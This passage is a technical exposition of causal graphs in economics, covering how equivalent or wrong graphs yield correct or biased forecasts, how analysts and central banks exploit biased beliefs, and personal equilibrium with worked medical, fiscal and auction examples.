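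In the six-variable example, the only possibly causal path from pavement to slip is the arrow between them, so wet pavement has the same effect on slipping in every equivalent graph. The effect of a broken pipe differs between the graphs because the path pipe – season – rain → pavement → slip starts with a plain line. In one of them, breaking a pipe changes the season and therefore the rain.

### When the action has no parents

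Models of choice can often avoid this problem. In most of Spiegler's examples, the action has no parents in the person's graph, and equivalent graphs in which the action has no parents always imply the same effects of that action.

To prove this, let a be an action with no parents in the subjective graph R. Its factor in the formula is simply p(a), and the probability of a under the fitted belief is also p(a). Deleting the factor is therefore the same as conditioning on a:

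p_R(all other variables | do(a)) = p_R(a, all other variables) / p(a) = p_R(all other variables | a)

If a has no parents in another graph Q, the same is true of p_Q. If R and Q are also equivalent, then p_R = p_Q, so the two graphs predict the same effects. This holds for any objective distribution p, including one that fits neither graph.

Equivalent graphs can disagree about the effects of an action if the action has a parent in either graph. One patient believes medicine → chemical → health, and another believes the equivalent fork, medicine ← chemical → health. With the 16 observations, both expect 53% of people who take the medicine to be healthy, compared with 47% of the others. The first patient thinks taking the medicine would raise their own chance of being healthy from 47% to 53%. The second thinks their chance would stay at 50%, because people take the medicine in response to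 a high chemical level, and taking it doesn't affect the chemical. If the medicine has unpleasant side effects, only the first patient has any reason to take it.

### Conditioning or intervening

An economist who models a person's beliefs with a causal graph must also specify how that person evaluates actions. The agent in Ellis and Thysen's model intervenes, using p_R(outcome | do(action)), whereas the agent in Spiegler's 2014 model conditions on the action, using p_R(outcome | action), and on any signal received. The two methods agree when the action has no parents in the graph, but otherwise they can lead to opposite choices.

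If the doctor who believes tangles → treatment conditions on the treatment, they will expect 50% of patients to be healthy after treatment a and 40% after b, just as the doctor with the equivalent graph does. They will then choose a, although their own graph implies that b is better. Cheryl would make the same mistake by giving up bananas to prevent migraines.

Conditioning and intervening also agree if the person observes all of the action's parents before choosing. The factor p(action | parents) then cancels out, leaving

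p_R(outcome | parents, do(action)) = p_R(outcome | parents, action)

In an example from *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (Spiegler, 2021), a firm observes an indicator of demand before deciding how much to produce. The price depends on both demand and the quantity produced. Demand is a parent of the firm's action, but the firm conditions on both demand and its own quantity, so it doesn't mistake the effect of high demand for an effect of producing more.

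The choice between the two methods therefore matters only if the action has a parent that the person doesn't observe. Ellis and Thysen point out that, when the data come from a person's own past behavior, such a graph describes someone who thinks a variable they can't see affects their choices. The graph is easier to understand when the data come from other people. A doctor reading old records may not know which patients had tangles, but the doctors who treated them might have known and chosen treatments accordingly.

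### Wrong graphs that predict every intervention

Peters and Bühlmann prove that a graph gives the right effect for every intervention on a single variable, whatever data the true graph produces, if and only if it contains every arrow of the true graph. It may also contain extra arrows, as long as none runs from an effect back to one of its causes, because that would create a loop. Ambuehl and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they write that a person who wants to predict the effects of interventions needs a graph "identical" to the true one, and will otherwise be wrong about some intervention for some strengths of the causal effects.

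Extra arrows are harmless because they only add non-descendants to a variable's true parents. By the Markov condition, the added variables don't change that variable's probabilities once its true parents are known, so every factor in the formula keeps its correct value. Deleting the factor for the variable being set therefore gives the correct result. The same argument covers interventions on several variables at once.

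Conversely, suppose the true graph contains x → y and the person's graph R does not. The true graph could produce data in which x affects y and all other variables are independent. In R, x and y either have no link or have the arrow y → x. Either way, the person will wrongly predict that setting x has no effect on y.

In the medicine example, the true graph is medicine → chemical ← health. A patient who adds medicine → health will measure an effect of zero along the new arrow and be right about every intervention. Now take a patient who also links all three variables but believes that the chemical affects health:

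- medicine → chemical
- medicine → health
- chemical → health

This graph is complete, so the patient's predictions from observation are all correct. But with the 16 observations, the patient will think that setting the chemical to a high level makes 62.5% of people healthy and setting it to a low level makes 37.5% healthy. In fact, half would be healthy in both cases. The patient is still right that the medicine has no effect on health, because the medicine has no parents in either graph and the fitted belief is correct. The reversed arrow causes no harm unless the patient finds a way to change the chemical without the medicine.

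The number of wrong arrows is a poor measure of how misleading a graph is. Peters and Bühlmann compare two graphs with five variables, each of which differs from the true graph by one arrow. The graph with an extra arrow gets all 20 effects of one variable on another right. The graph with a reversed arrow can get eight of them wrong.

Predicting interventions requires a stricter condition than predicting observations, because adding arrows is still safe but reversing a covered arrow can make the predictions wrong. However, someone who knows the true causal order of the variables and has measured all their common causes does not need the true graph. They can draw every arrow that the order allows and use the data to find which effects are zero.

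### Agents that adapt to change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether an agent can cope with changes in its environment without knowing what causes what. Suppose the two doctors move to a ward where a drug has removed every patient's plaque. They have to bet on whether a patient is healthy, at odds that would be fair if 45% of patients were healthy. The first doctor will bet on health and the second on disease. They agreed about every patient in the original data, but at most one of them will do well in the new ward.

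Richens and Everitt proved a general version of this. If an agent makes optimal decisions after each of a large set of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the true causal graph and probabilities for all the variables that affect its payoff, even if the agent stores nothing that looks like a graph. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak effects.

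The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent knows what has changed.
- The changes include every way of altering a variable that doesn't depend on the other variables, as well as random mixtures of such changes. They also cover variables that the agent can't observe.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The decision doesn't affect the payoff by changing the environment, so the theorem covers betting on a patient's health but not treating the patient. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to decisions of the second kind.

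The result also allows for rare exceptions in which the probabilities are finely balanced, as when a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average.

A person who has only faced one stable environment does not meet these demanding conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to expect their graph to be correct, however well they predict what they see.

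## Which beliefs stay correct when the graph is wrong

A person with a wrong graph can still be right about many things. The patient who believes medicine → chemical → health is wrong about how medicine and health are related. But given the 16 observations, this patient correctly expects half of all patients to be healthy, 75% of those on the medicine to have a high chemical level, and 60% of those with a high level to be healthy. These three beliefs would match the true frequencies in any other data too.

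A lemma that Spiegler takes from *Data Monkeys* identifies all the beliefs of this kind:

The subjective belief p_R gives the correct joint distribution of a set of variables, for every objective distribution p, if and only if the set is an ancestral clique in some graph equivalent to R.

A set of variables is an ancestral clique if every two members are directly linked and every parent of a member is also in the set. The lemma assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability.

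### Testing a set of variables

Suppose the set is an ancestral clique in R itself. Its members have no parents outside it, so they can come first in the causal order. When we sum the factorization formula over all the other variables, latest first, each of their terms sums to 1. The remaining terms contain only members of the set, which are all linked, so by the chain rule of probability their product is the set's true distribution. If the set is an ancestral clique only in an equivalent graph Q, the same argument applies to p_Q, which equals p_R.

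Suppose two members of the set have no link in R. If the only correlation in the data is between these two, p_R will wrongly treat them as independent. In the remaining case, the members are all linked but do not form an ancestral clique in any equivalent graph. There is then a v-collider among the members and their ancestors, and the person may neglect a correlation between the v-collider's two parents.

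For three variables with two arrows, the lemma gives these results:

| Set of variables | Chain or fork | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| one outer variable | always correct | always correct |
| the middle variable | always correct | can be wrong |
| the middle variable and one outer variable | always correct | can be wrong |
| both outer variables | can be wrong | can be wrong |
| all three variables | can be wrong | can be wrong |

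In the chain medicine → chemical → health, the medicine and the chemical form an ancestral clique. The chemical and health do not, because the chemical has a parent outside the set, the medicine. But they do form one in the equivalent fork, medicine ← chemical → health, so the patient is right about them as well. The medicine and health are not linked in either graph.

A collider is the only graph in its equivalence class. The outer variables have no parents, so each is an ancestral clique by itself. The middle variable is not in any ancestral clique, because any ancestral set that contains it must also contain both of its parents, which are not linked.

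Suppose another patient believes medicine → health ← chemical. In the 16 observations, the chemical is high in 62.5% of all cases but in only 50% of those without the medicine. Among people who don't take the medicine, 75% of those with a high level and 25% of those with a low level are healthy. Because this patient thinks the chemical has nothing to do with the medicine, they use the overall figure of 62.5%:

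p_R(healthy | no medicine) = 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.25 ≈ 0.56

The correct figure is 0.50. Among people who take the medicine, half are healthy whether the chemical is high or low, so the patient is right about them. The patient therefore concludes that the medicine is harmful. They also believe that 53% of all patients are healthy, although a count would show 50%.

### When a wrong graph does not affect a choice

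The lemma also shows when a person can safely use a wrong graph to make a decision. Suppose an action has no parents in the true graph or in the person's graph, and the person observes nothing before choosing. As Ambuehl and colleagues explain, the person is then certain to judge the action's effects correctly if and only if the action and the variables that affect the person's payoff together form an ancestral clique in some equivalent graph. When they do, the person is right about the joint distribution of these variables, and so about how the payoff variables depend on the action.

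The patient who believes the chain and cares about health does not meet this condition, because the chain has no direct link between medicine and health. A laboratory worker whose only task is to control the chemical could use the same graph without risk. The patient who believes medicine → health ← chemical links medicine to health, but the two are not an ancestral clique because health has another parent, the chemical.

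Someone who observes another variable before choosing has to condition on it too, and may have wrong beliefs about the larger set of variables.

### Perfect graphs and average forecasts

A perfect graph has no v-colliders, so any two direct causes of the same variable have an arrow between them. Chains, forks, empty graphs and complete graphs are all perfect. By the Verma–Pearl theorem, two perfect graphs over the same variables are equivalent if they have the same skeleton.

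Every arrow in a perfect graph, meaning one without v-colliders, is reversed in some equivalent graph. Meek's rules find all the compelled arrows by starting from those in v-colliders, so they find none in a perfect graph. If a graph has a v-collider, the two arrows that form it are compelled. Perfect graphs are therefore the only ones in which observational data cannot determine the direction of any arrow.

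In a perfect graph, any set of variables that are all linked to one another is an ancestral clique in some equivalent graph. A single variable counts as such a set, so a person with a perfect graph never misjudges how often a variable takes each of its values.

Spiegler uses this result to study whether people can be "systematically fooled". Economists often assume that people have rational expectations, meaning that they know all the relevant statistical regularities. Their forecasts may be wrong, but the errors cancel out on average. Errors can also cancel out for people who misunderstand how the variables are related, although some economists treat this property as the meaning of rational expectations. Thomas Sargent has illustrated the property with Lincoln's remark that nobody can fool all of the people all of the time.

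Suppose a person with a perfect graph observes x and forecasts y. Averaging their beliefs over the true frequencies of x gives

the sum, over all values of x, of p(x) · p_R(y | x) = the sum of p_R(x) · p_R(y | x) = p_R(y) = p(y)

The first and last steps are valid because the person is right about x and y separately. For example, the patient who believes the chain expects 53% of people who take the medicine to be healthy, and 47% of those who don't. Half of all patients take the medicine, so the average forecast is 50%, which is correct.

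A person's forecasts can be right on average even if they learn nothing from the evidence. Someone with an empty graph, for example, makes the same forecast whatever they observe.

The result also depends on how much the person observes. Suppose medicine and health are independent, each is present half the time, and the chemical is high only when both are present, which is 25% of the time. Someone who believes the chain and observes both medicine and health will put the probability of a high level at 75% when both are present and zero otherwise. Their forecast averages 19%, even though their graph is perfect. Spiegler proves that errors are certain to cancel out only if the observed variables are all linked to each other, or fall into groups that are linked in this way and have no path between them. The chain fails this condition because medicine and health have a path between them but no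 link.

This can prevent trade in financial markets, even when traders with different graphs disagree about what an asset is worth. Suppose each trader forecasts their gain from their private information and their own action, and has a perfect graph with an arrow from the information to the action. Their forecasts are then right on average. If trading has a small cost, they will trade only when they expect a gain, so everyone who trades would have to gain on average. This is impossible, because one trader's gain is another's loss. Spiegler concludes that such traders will not trade, apart from rare mistakes.

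Even when everyone's forecasts are right on average, some people may consistently lose. In *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers*, Antler and Spiegler (2024) model consumers who try to infer a product's hidden charges from its advertised price. Different consumers overlook different factors that affect both. Each consumer's forecasts are right on average, but the people who buy at any given time are the ones who expect the lowest charges, so buyers tend to pay more than they expected.

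### How a v-collider creates a bias

For any graph that contains a v-collider, there is some data for which the person's average forecast of some variable is wrong. For example, the patient who believes medicine → health ← chemical expects 50% of people on the medicine and 56% of the others to be healthy. These forecasts average 53%, but the true rate is 50%.

Spiegler's own numerical example has four yes-or-no variables, and it works like a game with two coins and a bell. The bell rings if at least one coin shows heads. The player wins a prize if the bell rings and the second coin shows heads. The player hears the bell but doesn't see the coins, and has this graph:

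- first coin → bell
- second coin → bell
- second coin → prize
- bell → prize

The coins are fair, but a hidden mechanism makes them always match. The bell therefore rings half the time, and the player wins every time it does. The true average chance of winning is 1/2.

The player thinks the coins are independent. They believe that three of the four possible results make the bell ring and that two of those three win the prize. So they estimate the chance of winning at 2/3 if the bell rings and 0 if it doesn't. Their average estimate is

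1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/3

This calculation uses cases that never occur. If the coins always match, there is no data on what the bell does when they differ, so the fitted belief is not strictly defined. Spiegler notes that a small change to the probabilities fixes this without affecting the argument. If the coins differ in 1% of tosses, the player can learn that the bell rings in those cases and that the prize depends on the second coin. Their average estimate is then 0.337, while the true value is still 0.5.

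The coins differ only 1% of the time, but the player thinks they differ half the time, so the average estimate depends heavily on what happens in that 1% of cases.

### How adding an arrow can make things worse

Now suppose the player's graph omits the arrow from the second coin to the prize. The player then estimates the chance of winning directly from how often they win when the bell rings, and this estimate is always right. The second coin does affect the prize, but adding the missing arrow to the player's graph lowers the average estimate from 1/2 to 1/3.

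Adding arrows to the true graph is always harmless for predicting observations, but this player's graph also lacks a link between the coins. The player makes mistakes because the graph has the added arrow to the prize without that link. With both the arrow and the link, the player would make no mistakes. Adding only the link would also be harmless, because the graph would then have no v-collider.

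Spiegler gives a general test for when a v-collider can bias the forecast of y from x. The forecast is right on average for all data if and only if, in the graph containing only x, y and their ancestors, x d-separates y from both parents of every v-collider. The bell d-separates the prize from both coins unless there is an arrow from the second coin to the prize.

### Exploiting the public's forecasts

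Other people can take advantage of these biases. Recall Spiegler's private sector, which believes action → inflation ← output and so thinks that the central bank's policy and output are independent. It observes the bank's policy before forecasting inflation, and only unexpected inflation affects output:

output = inflation − forecast + random noise

If forecasts are right on average, the bank can't raise average output. But the private sector's graph has a v-collider at inflation, so its forecasts can be wrong on average.

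In the simpler working-paper version, Spiegler assumes that inflation is either high (1) or low (0) and that tight policy always keeps it low. Let loose policy produce high inflation 80% of the time, and suppose the bank loosens in half of all periods. The forecast affects output, so it has to be consistent with data that it helps to produce. If the noise is very small, the private sector will forecast 0 after the bank tightens and 0.4 after it loosens, which leads to these outcomes:

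| Policy and inflation | Share of all periods | Output (approximately) |
|---|---|---|
| tight, low inflation | 50% | 0 |
| loose, high inflation | 40% | 0.6 |
| loose, low inflation | 10% | −0.4 |

To forecast inflation after the bank loosens, the private sector looks at how often inflation is high at each level of output when policy is loose. Inflation is always high when output is near 0.6 and always low when output is near −0.4. Output is almost never near 0 after the bank loosens. When it is, inflation is usually low, because moving output from −0.4 to 0 takes a smaller shock than moving it from 0.6 to 0.

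The private sector should now weight these answers by how often each output level follows loose policy. Because it thinks output is independent of policy, it uses the frequencies for all periods instead:

0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

The correct forecast would be 0.8. Over all periods, the private sector's forecasts average 0.2 while inflation averages 0.4, so the bank raises average output by 0.2.

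More generally, if loose policy produces high inflation with probability β and the bank loosens with probability α, the forecast after loosening is αβ. The average gain in output is α(β − αβ), or αβ(1 − α), which reaches its maximum of β/4 when α is 1/2.

The bank has to vary its policy for this to work, even though loosening would give it more output than tightening in any single period. If it always loosened, the overall frequencies of output would be the same as the frequencies after loosening, so the forecasts would be correct and the bank would lose its advantage.

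The private sector could also have a wrong graph without letting the central bank use predictable inflation to raise output. If it believed action → output → inflation, its graph would be perfect, because no variable has two unlinked direct causes, and its inflation forecasts would be right on average. Economists in the 1970s argued that a central bank could not raise output this way, and the debate focused on whether people have rational expectations. Spiegler shows that the conclusion can hold under the much weaker assumption that the private sector's graph is perfect.

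A firm can exploit a similar mistake by sponsoring reviews. Suppose half of all products are good, and a review gives one star for good quality and one for sponsorship. Consumers know how often firms sponsor reviews, but they think sponsorship is unrelated to quality. If sponsorship costs almost nothing, the firm does best by sponsoring half the reviews of bad products and none of good ones. A quarter of all reviews are then sponsored, and three quarters of all products get one star.

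A product with one star is either good and unsponsored or bad and sponsored. Consumers think the chance that it is good is 3/4, but it is 2/3. They recognize products with no stars as bad, so their average estimate of quality is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, compared with the true value of 1/2. Spiegler proves that the firm can gain at most 1/16 on average in this example, so even a consumer with an imperfect graph has some protection.

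### Why normal variables are an exception

If the variables are jointly normal, a person's forecasts are right on average whatever graph they believe. Fitting a graph to such data means linearly regressing each variable on its parents, and a regression predicts a variable's mean when its parents are at their means. The person is right about the means of the variables without parents, so, working down the graph, they are right about every other mean too.

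The fitted belief is also jointly normal, so the forecast of y from x is a straight line:

forecast of y = mean of y + b · (x − mean of x)

A wrong graph can give the wrong slope b, but the last term still averages to zero because x's deviations above and below its mean cancel out. This doesn't hold for the yes-or-no variables in the coin game, because their effects can depend on combinations of causes.

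The exception covers averages only. A v-collider can still distort a variable's variance, although Ambuehl and colleagues write that any graph fitted to jointly normal data implies the correct distribution of each variable. Suppose y = x + z, where x and z each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, but a person who believes x → y ← z with no link between x and z will think it is 2. In *Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2019) prove that a graph with a v-collider gives the wrong variance for at least one variable in almost all jointly normal data.

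### How large the errors can be

Perfect graphs can still lead to large mistakes about how variables are related. Eliaz and colleagues imagine an analyst who wants to convince an audience that two variables are strongly correlated. The analyst can't change the data but can choose which other variables to include and how to connect them.

For example, a drug company wants to show that a new drug helps people survive for ten years. It cannot observe this yet, so it chooses a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, from what may be many candidates and fits the chain dose → biomarker → survival.

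Call the variables x₁, x₂ and x₃, and give each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In a linear model, the chain implies that the correlation between its ends is the product of the two correlations along it:

inferred correlation of x₁ and x₃ = ρ₁₂ · ρ₂₃

Suppose the true correlation between x₁ and x₃ is zero. Each then explains a separate part of the variance of x₂. These parts are ρ₁₂² and ρ₂₃², and together they can't exceed the whole:

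ρ₁₂² + ρ₂₃² ≤ 1

Since (ρ₁₂ − ρ₂₃)² ≥ 0, we have 2ρ₁₂ρ₂₃ ≤ ρ₁₂² + ρ₂₃² ≤ 1, so the inferred correlation ρ₁₂ρ₂₃ is at most 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when x₂ is the average of x₁ and x₃, because both correlations along the chain are then about 0.71.

Real data can come close to this limit. In a World Health Organization database, Eliaz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between a country's urban population and deaths from liver cancer among men. With coal consumption as the intermediate variable, the chain implies a correlation of 0.43. The chain also makes a plausible story, in which cities burn more coal and coal causes cancer. The inferred correlations were modest with only ten candidates for the intermediate variable, but approached 0.5 with hundreds.

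### Longer chains

The analyst can do better with more intermediate variables. We can see why by representing each variable as an arrow of length 1, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 1 corresponds to an angle of 0°, and a correlation of 0 corresponds to an angle of 90°.

The analyst wants to maximize the product of the cosines along the chain. Take any variable in the middle and hold its two neighbors fixed. Its arrow should lie in the same plane as theirs, because tilting it out of the plane weakens both correlations. If the angle between the neighbors is γ and the middle arrow is at an angle α from one of them, the product is

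cos α · cos(γ − α) = ½ [cos γ + cos(2α − γ)]

This is largest when α = γ/2, so the arrow should be exactly halfway between its neighbors. Since this is true of every intermediate variable, the best chain divides the whole angle into equal parts. If the ends are uncorrelated, the results are:

| Intermediate variables | Angle between neighbors | Correlation of neighbors | Inferred correlation of the ends |
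|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 30° | 0.866 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 22.5° | 0.924 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 9° | 0.988 | 0.88 |
| 99 | 0.9° | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The inferred correlation approaches 1 because the cosine of a small angle is very close to 1. Doubling the number of links halves each angle, so each cosine falls short of 1 by only about a quarter as much as before. There are twice as many links, so the total shortfall is roughly halved.

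For n variables and a true correlation r between the ends, the maximum is

[cos(arccos r / (n − 1))]ⁿ⁻¹

With enough intermediate variables, the inferred correlation can approach 1 even if the true correlation, r, is negative. If r is −0.5, one intermediate variable can produce an inferred correlation of +0.25, and two can produce +0.45.

Each link in such a chain is a true correlation, and the analyst is right about the mean and variance of every variable. An audience can therefore find the error only by checking correlations between variables that are not neighbors in the chain, such as the two ends.

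Eliaz and colleagues prove that, for almost all data, no other linear model with the same number of variables can exceed this maximum if its variances are all correct. They require correct variances because even a lay audience might notice a model in which inflation is far more volatile than in real life.

Without the restriction, a v-collider can produce a larger false correlation with three variables. Suppose the analyst fits x₁ → x₃ ← x₂ and chooses an x₂ that has a correlation of −0.99 with x₁ and otherwise depends only on x₃. The model then implies a correlation of 0.70 between x₁ and x₃, although the true one is zero, but it also implies a variance for x₃ that is about 100 times too large. The false correlation in models of this type cannot exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71, so a long enough chain can still produce a larger one.

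The limits are lower for chains of yes-or-no variables in which both values are equally common. If the ends are actually uncorrelated, the paper's formula gives a maximum implied correlation of 1/4 with one intermediate variable, although its text gives the value as 1/3. As the chain grows, the maximum rises toward a limit of 1/e, about 0.37. The implied correlation can exceed 1/4 if the intermediate variable's values are not equally common. In the earlier example where either the medicine or good health always makes the chemical high, the chemical is high in 75% of cases, and the chain implies a correlation of 1/3 between medicine and health.

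## When the person's own actions produce the data

In the 16 observations, half the patients took the medicine, whatever anyone believed about it. In the long run, people take a medicine more or less often depending on what they think it does. Their behavior then helps determine the objective distribution p, and the belief they fit to p may depend on how they behave.

The patient who believes medicine → chemical → health needs p(health | chemical) to judge the medicine. This is the frequency of good health among everyone with a given chemical level, whether or not they took the medicine. Because the medicine itself raises the level, a high level is weaker evidence of good health when many people take the medicine. The patient's estimate of the medicine's effect therefore depends on how many people take it.

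A person with the correct graph doesn't have this problem, because p(health | medicine) is the same whether 10% or 90% of people take the medicine. With a wrong graph, the action that looks best may depend on how often the person already takes it. Spiegler therefore uses an equilibrium concept, called personal equilibrium, even for a single decision maker. It is a pattern of behavior that is optimal given the beliefs the person forms by fitting their graph to the data that this behavior produces. We can picture a long line of people who each face the same decision once and learn from the records of everyone before them. Their choices together produce the records, though no single choice changes them noticeably.

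### A government that fears debt

In an example from Spiegler, a government chooses between fiscal expansion, which pays for social programs, and austerity. Growth is high half the time under either policy. Public debt is high only if the government expands and growth is low, so the true graph is policy → debt ← growth. The government believes that debt holds back growth, so its graph is policy → debt → growth. The two graphs have the same skeleton, but only the true one has a v-collider, so they are not equivalent.

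The government's payoff is 1 if it expands, plus g if growth is high. It doesn't care about debt for its own sake. Since policy has no effect on growth, expansion is always better by 1.

Let q be the share of periods in which the government expands. The data then show that

- debt is always low after austerity,
- debt is low half the time after expansion,
- growth is never high when debt is high, and
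- growth is high with probability 1/(2 − q) when debt is low.

The last figure depends on policy. Debt is low in all periods of austerity and half the periods of expansion, which together make up 1 − q/2 of all periods. Growth is high in half of all periods, and debt is low in every one of those, so the share of low-debt periods with high growth is (1/2)/(1 − q/2) = 1/(2 − q).

The government combines these frequencies along its chain:

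p_R(high growth | austerity) = 1/(2 − q)

p_R(high growth | expansion) = 1/2 × 1/(2 − q)

It concludes that austerity raises the chance of high growth by 1/(4 − 2q), so it prefers austerity if g is greater than 4 − 2q. For g = 3, its beliefs are as follows:

| Share of periods with expansion | Chance of high growth after austerity | Chance of high growth after expansion | Expected payoff from austerity | Expected payoff from expansion |
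|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 2.5 |

A government that always follows the same policy, whether expansion or austerity, will want to switch to the other. The only personal equilibrium is to expand half the time. The government then expects high growth with probability 2/3 after austerity and 1/3 after expansion, although the true probability is 1/2 in both cases. It gives up a payoff of 1 in every period of austerity without making high growth more likely.

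More generally, always expanding is an equilibrium only if g is at most 2, and always choosing austerity is one only if g is at least 4. When g is between 2 and 4, the government expands with probability 2 − g/2, which makes the two policies look equally good.

Austerity looks best when it is rare because low debt is then a reliable sign of high growth. When austerity is common, debt is low whether or not the economy is growing, so low debt is weak evidence of high growth.

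### Rare deviations

If the government always expands, the data contain no periods of austerity, and p(debt | austerity) is undefined. Spiegler solves this by assuming that people occasionally take each action by mistake, which economists call trembling. A pattern of behavior is a personal equilibrium if it is the limit of patterns with rarer and rarer trembles, in which the person takes actions that look inferior only by trembling.

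Without trembles, a government that was always austere could believe anything about expansion, such as that it would destroy all growth, and never see evidence against it. With trembles, it sees that debt stays low after half of its rare expansions. If g is 3, it will conclude that expansion is better. Its mistakes in equilibrium therefore come from misinterpreting accurate data on both policies, not from a lack of experience with the alternative.

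Spiegler proves that a personal equilibrium always exists, although the person may have to mix actions. The two-action case shows why. For a given size of tremble, the apparent advantage of one action over the other changes continuously with its frequency. If each action looks worse than the other when the person almost always takes it, the advantage must be zero at some frequency in between, and that frequency is an equilibrium. Someone with correct beliefs never needs to mix, because an action with the highest expected payoff remains best however often they take it.

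### The dieter's dilemma

*Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) gives an everyday version called the dieter's dilemma. Half of all people are healthy, whatever they do. A blood chemical is abnormal only in people who are unhealthy and don't take a certain dietary supplement. The supplement hides this symptom but doesn't affect health. But the dieter believes the causal chain is supplement → chemical → health. Good health is worth 1, and the supplement costs k.

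This is the government's problem again, with skipping the supplement in place of expansion and an abnormal chemical level in place of high debt. If a share s of people take the supplement, the dieter thinks it raises the chance of good health by

1 / (2 + 2s)

The apparent benefit is 50 percentage points if almost nobody takes the supplement and 25 points if almost everybody does. If k is between 0.25 and 0.5, the equilibrium share is

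s = (1 − 2k) / 2k

At a cost of 0.4, a quarter of people take the supplement, and the average waste across the whole population is 0.1 per person. At a cost of 0.25, everyone takes it, and the average waste rises to 0.25. A cheaper supplement can therefore cause more waste. Ambuehl and colleagues add that people take less of the supplement when the symptom is a less reliable sign of the disease, because the supplement then appears less beneficial.

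Feedback can also reinforce a habit. Suppose another supplement raises a blood marker, but only in healthy people, and the dieter believes supplement → marker → health. When few people take it, those without the marker are about as likely to be healthy as anyone else, and the apparent benefit is only 25 points. When nearly everyone takes it, people without the marker are nearly all unhealthy. The dieter then expects anyone who stops taking the supplement to become unhealthy, so the apparent benefit is 50 points. If people take it only when the apparent benefit exceeds 40 points, there is one equilibrium in which nobody takes it and another in which everybody does. Two communities with the same biology and the same wrong graph could have opposite habits, each apparently supported by the community's own data.

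### When there is no feedback

Even when a person's graph is wrong, their beliefs about the effects of an action may not depend on how often they take it. Spiegler calls this property consequentialist rationality. Suppose the person chooses without observing anything first. The property then holds if every variable that the person does not regard as a direct effect of the action is in fact independent of the action, given the variable's parents in the person's graph.

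This follows from checking each term in the factorization formula. If a term conditions on the action, the action's frequency can't affect it. If it doesn't, the independence means it has the same value among people who took the action and people who didn't, so the proportion of people in each group doesn't matter.

The government fails this test because it thinks growth depends only on debt, while growth and policy are dependent given debt. A government that believed only that policy affects debt, with growth unconnected to either, would pass, because growth is in fact independent of policy. Its graph is also wrong, since it leaves out the effect of growth on debt. This second government would always choose expansion.

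According to Ambuehl and colleagues, *Robust personal equilibrium effects in misspecified causal models* (Carbajal and Nachbar, 2025) proves that when consequentialist rationality fails, feedback occurs for all but a negligible set of the distributions consistent with the true graph. One exception in the fiscal example would be a world in which growth happened to have no effect on debt. But feedback in beliefs need not change behavior. If g is below 2, the government's beliefs still vary with its policy, but it expands in any case.

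### Buyers and central banks

Economists knew about some of these mistakes before they used causal graphs. In one of Spiegler's examples, a buyer bids for an object whose value only the seller knows. Suppose the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the object is worth 0.3 more to the buyer than to the seller. The seller accepts any bid at or above the seller's own value.

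If the buyer bids b, the seller accepts with probability b, and the objects that change hands are worth an average of b/2 to the seller. The buyer's expected gain is

b × (b/2 + 0.3 − b)

The best bid is therefore 0.3. There are two natural ways to get this wrong:

- **Ignoring what acceptance reveals.** The buyer leaves out the arrow from the seller's value to the seller's asking price, and so expects an average object, worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Maximizing b × (0.8 − b) gives a bid of 0.4. Bids affect neither the seller's value nor the asking price, so there is no feedback.
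- **Relying on past purchases.** The buyer believes bid → trade → value and looks at what earlier purchases were worth. If the usual bid is 0.4, they were worth 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 on average, and maximizing b × (0.5 − b) gives a bid of 0.25. But lower bids attract worse objects, so the next estimate is lower still. The process settles at a bid of 0.2.

The first buyer bids too much and the second bids too little. Each gains about 11% less than a buyer who understands the situation.

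The first mistake is an example of cursed equilibrium (Eyster and Rabin 2005), in which players neglect the information in other people's actions. Jehiel's (2005) analogy-based equilibrium also covers it. In that model, people group situations together and expect the average behavior across the group in each one, which corresponds to removing arrows from the true graph. The second mistake comes from Esponda (2008). Personal equilibrium includes such cases by giving the person a suitable graph. It is a special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium (Esponda and Pouzo 2016), in which a person considers a set of possible models, perhaps all wrong, and acts on the one closest to the data that their own behavior generates. The set may contain any kind of statistical model, whereas in personal equilibrium it contains every distribution consistent with one causal graph. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) review this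 wider theory for both single agents and games.

Spiegler also uses the second kind of reasoning to restate an argument by Thomas Sargent about central banks. Suppose unemployment is normally 5%, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point. The bank wants to minimize the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. The public correctly anticipates the bank's policy, so the bank does best by aiming for zero inflation.

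But the bank believes policy → inflation → unemployment and overlooks the public's expectations. If it has been aiming for zero inflation, it will see from random variation that an extra point of inflation goes with one point less unemployment. It will therefore aim for 2.5% inflation, hoping to bring unemployment down to 2.5%. The public comes to expect 2.5% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5%. The bank still sees the same trade-off around the new average, so it aims for 3.75%, and so on. In equilibrium, inflation and unemployment are both 5%.

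### When acting protects against reverse causality

The government and the dieter both reverse an arrow, and both are worse off as a result. In *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, Spiegler shows that a person's own influence on the data can also make such a mistake harmless.

Suppose money growth determines inflation, apart from a random shock. The private sector observes money growth and forecasts inflation. Employment then depends on both inflation and the forecast:

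employment = inflation − λ × forecast + random shock

All variables are jointly normal and measured as deviations from their averages. If λ is 0, the forecast has no effect on employment. If λ is 1, only the unexpected part of inflation affects employment. The private sector has the causation backward and thinks employment is an independent cause of inflation.

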